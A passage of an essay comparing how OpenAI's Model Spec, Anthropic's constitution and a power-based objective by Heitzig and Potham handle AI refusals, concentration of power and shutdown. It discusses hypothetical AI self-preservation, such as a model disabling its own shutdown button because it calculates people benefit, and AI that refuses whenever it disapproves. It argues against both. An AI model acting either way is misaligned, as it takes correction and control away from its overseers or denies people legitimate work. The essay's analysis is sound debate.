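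The answer then depends on what counts as "illegitimate". A candidate who wins an election gains power over other people, and so does one who rigs it. An AI can't decide which one to help by measuring how many goals each could reach. It has to judge how they are getting the power and whether anyone can hold them to account, which is closer to Rawls's way of deciding which claims count than to measuring power in bits.

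OpenAI is more wary of asking a model to make broad judgements of this kind. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the thinking behind the company's rules for its models, favours wide access to AI and opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". But OpenAI does not want models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society. It says this would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions on a very broad scale, and that it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. It has also promised never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

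Both companies have a point. An AI that never refuses will help whoever controls it, including a tyrant, while one that refuses whenever it disapproves gives a lot of power to the people who decide what it disapproves of. A narrow rule against helping people seize power is easier to defend than a general duty to improve society, because people who disagree about most political questions can still agree that nobody should rig an election.

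Anthropic's rules also differ sharply from Heitzig and Potham's objective on shutdown. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says the constitution's top priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down. (Carlsmith helped to write the constitution but was not speaking for Anthropic.) A model that followed this rule would leave its destroy button working even if it calculated that people would be more powerful with the button disabled. This is safer than relying on the model's own estimate of how much people need it, which is most likely to be wrong when something has gone wrong with the model.

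A company's models may not behave as its published rules intend. The current version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. It also says that it covers the company's mainline, general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. That exception could matter a good deal here, because the people best placed to seize power with an AI's help, those who run governments, armies and AI companies, are also the most likely to have specialised models.
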